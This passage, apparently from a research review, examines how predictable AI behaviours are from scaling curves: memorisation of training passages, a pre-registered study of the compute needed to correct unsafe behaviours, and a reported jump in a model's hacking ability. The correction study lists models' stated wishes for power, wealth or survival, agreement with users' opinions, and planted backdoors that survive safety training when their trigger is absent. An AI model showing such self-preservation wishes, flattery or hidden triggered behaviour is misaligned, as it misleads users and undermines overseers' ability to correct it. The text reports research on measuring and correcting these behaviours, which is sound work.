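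Other researchers have since replicated the study, but the original question was still open in June 2026, according to Biderman, Khan and colleagues. The 2023 paper suggested putting sensitive passages early in the training data, so that an early checkpoint would show whether the model was memorising them. The suggestion relied on a finding that a passage's position in the data didn't affect whether the model memorised it. Later studies with better methods found that models are more likely to memorise passages they see late in training. An early check therefore gives little reassurance about sensitive text near the end of the data.

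Dentan, Buscaldi and colleagues (2024) address an easier version of the problem in *Predicting memorization within Large Language Models fine-tuned for classification*. During fine-tuning, they predict which examples the model will memorise. They make the prediction once the median training loss has fallen by about 95%, which in their tests with Mistral, an open model, happened within the first 20% to 40% of one pass through the data. Because the forecast comes during the run, it can help an engineer stop the run in time but not plan a larger model.

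### The cost of correcting unsafe behaviour

Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, measured safety-relevant behaviour directly at several model sizes. He studied how the training compute needed to bring an unwanted behaviour below a fixed rate grows with the number of parameters N, and fitted a power law, a N^α. With α = 0.6, a model ten times larger needs about four times as much of this compute.

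Canale registered the targets, the analysis and the decision rule before seeing the outcomes. An exponent α of 1 means that the cost of correction grows in proportion to model size. The verdict was "scaling helps" if the whole confidence interval for α lay below 0.9, and "alignment debt" if it lay above 1.1. If the interval crossed either limit, the risk was left undetermined. The intervals are wider than ordinary 95% intervals to allow for testing several risks at once.

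The first study reanalysed public data on adversarial training, in which classifiers are trained on inputs designed to fool them. The second added small sets of weights to Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 models and trained these weights to correct each behaviour.

| Behaviour to correct | Largest model | Exponent α | Interval | Registered verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam classifiers fooled by altered text | 2.6 billion parameters | 0.60 | 0.30 to 0.89 | Scaling helps |
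| False answers | 72 billion | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 | Scaling helps |
| Stated wishes for power, wealth or survival | 72 billion | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 | Scaling helps |
| Agreeing with the user's stated opinion | 72 billion | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 | Undetermined |
| Planted backdoor, trigger known | 14 billion | 1.01 | −0.15 to 2.17 | Undetermined |

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a particular phrase sets off. When the safety training didn't include the phrase, the backdoor survived at four of the five model sizes, so Canale could not estimate an exponent.

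Registration fixed the method in advance but did not include a predicted value for each exponent. The closest test to a forecast left out the largest model and used the others to predict how much training it would need. For the spam classifiers, the actual amount fell inside the predicted range. For agreeing with the user, the 72-billion-parameter model seemed in its first run to need far more training than predicted from the smaller models, which on its own would have looked like a break in the trend. Canale added two more runs with other random seeds, and both reached the target after 128 to 256 examples, inside the predicted range. With all three seeds the exponent was 0.83, and the verdict was still undetermined.

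Canale also registered a replication on models from another family, Qwen3, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Both "scaling helps" verdicts he tested held, with exponents of −0.53 for false answers and 0.30 for stated wishes. The second verdict depended on the smallest model, which lost general ability during the correction. Without that model, the exponent was 0.85, with a 95% interval of 0.52 to 1.20.

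These conclusions may not hold for larger models. In the Qwen2.5 results, the cost grew faster at the larger sizes. Canale estimated that the exponent near 72 billion parameters was about 1 for both false answers and stated wishes, though with wide intervals. Canale's explanation is that the term with the largest exponent gradually dominates a sum of power laws, so a fit to small models predicts too low a cost for large ones. The same explanation applies to aggregate loss curves.

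The result for false answers also depends on the target. The target was a rate of 10%, and larger models started closer to it, with rates falling from 53% at the smallest size to 12% at the largest. When Canale instead set the target at half of each model's starting rate, the exponent was 0.57, up from 0.09 when measured in a comparable way. The tests for false answers, stated wishes and agreement with the user all used questions with two answer choices, so it's unclear whether the exponents would be the same for ordinary conversation.

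### A jump in hacking ability

In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release widely because of its skill at hacking. Two months later, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks into an index and plotted the best models' scores against their release dates. Since early 2025, the scores had risen along a roughly straight line. Mythos Preview reached its score about 7 months earlier than that trend predicted (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead.

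Epoch AI gives two reasons why some observers had seen no difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. A few had tested an early version of Mythos Preview, which really was close to GPT-5.5. Several benchmarks were also nearly saturated, so both models scored close to the maximum and a large difference in ability produced a small difference in score. The gap became clear on newer benchmarks such as ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in a web browser's code into working attacks. A trend line built from saturated benchmarks will flatten, and a forecaster could mistake this for a limit on the ability itself.

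The jump was also uneven within the domain. Most of the benchmarks measure exploitation, the use of a known flaw to attack a program. The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Among 21 organisations, recorded serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models for this work, so more searching may explain much of the rise. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. A single curve for "cybersecurity" would combine two skills that may have improved at different rates.

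It's uncertain whether a forecast from learning curves would have missed the jump. Epoch AI plots models by date, and a model trained with much more compute than its predecessors can jump ahead on that plot while staying on a smooth curve against compute. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, argues in *Claude Mythos #3* (2026) that Mythos is not a break in the trend after allowing for its larger size and the time that had passed, but that the renewed ability to build larger models is effectively a break itself. The UK government's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), called the model a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly.

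Settling the question would require the training compute of each model and the scores of smaller models trained the same way. Anthropic could plot both, but outsiders can't. Public trends by date are therefore a poor substitute for a ladder of smaller models when a developer changes how fast it scales up training compute.

### Which subsets have been predictable

The table compares some of these results with earlier ones by how far each forecast extrapolated. The distances use different measures, so they are only roughly comparable.

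| What the forecast was for | Distance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's loss on OpenAI's internal code | Up to 10,000 times the compute of the fitted models | Accurate |
| Scores on eight separate benchmarks (Bhagia and colleagues) | 30 times the combined compute of the small models | Average error of 3.8 points, and over 10 on one test |
| Scores on a whole benchmark (Epoch AI) | 10 times the compute | Average error of 6 points |
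| Average score over GPT-3's test categories (Finnveden) | 8 times the compute | On the trend, with several categories above or below it |
| Compute needed to correct a behaviour (Canale) | About twice the model size | Inside the predicted range in two cases, one of them only after extra runs |
| Which passages a model memorises | 1.7 times the model size | A fifth of the memorised passages missed |

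Broad subsets, such as a whole domain or a large and varied benchmark, have been the most predictable, because errors on separate skills tend to cancel. The evidence supports forecasting benchmark scores to within a few points over about a tenfold increase in compute at most, and only if the smaller models already do better than chance. The GPT-4 forecast covered a much larger increase, but it is a single success that OpenAI chose to publish, and OpenAI's report includes no failed forecasts for comparison.

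Single tasks have been predictable about half the time or less, depending on how strictly the researcher judges predictability. Even a model more than half the size of the target was too small to forecast its behaviour on individual passages. Subset curves are meant to reveal skills that are narrower than a task but broader than a passage, such as carrying in addition. None of the tests in the table forecast the loss on such a skill at a larger scale.
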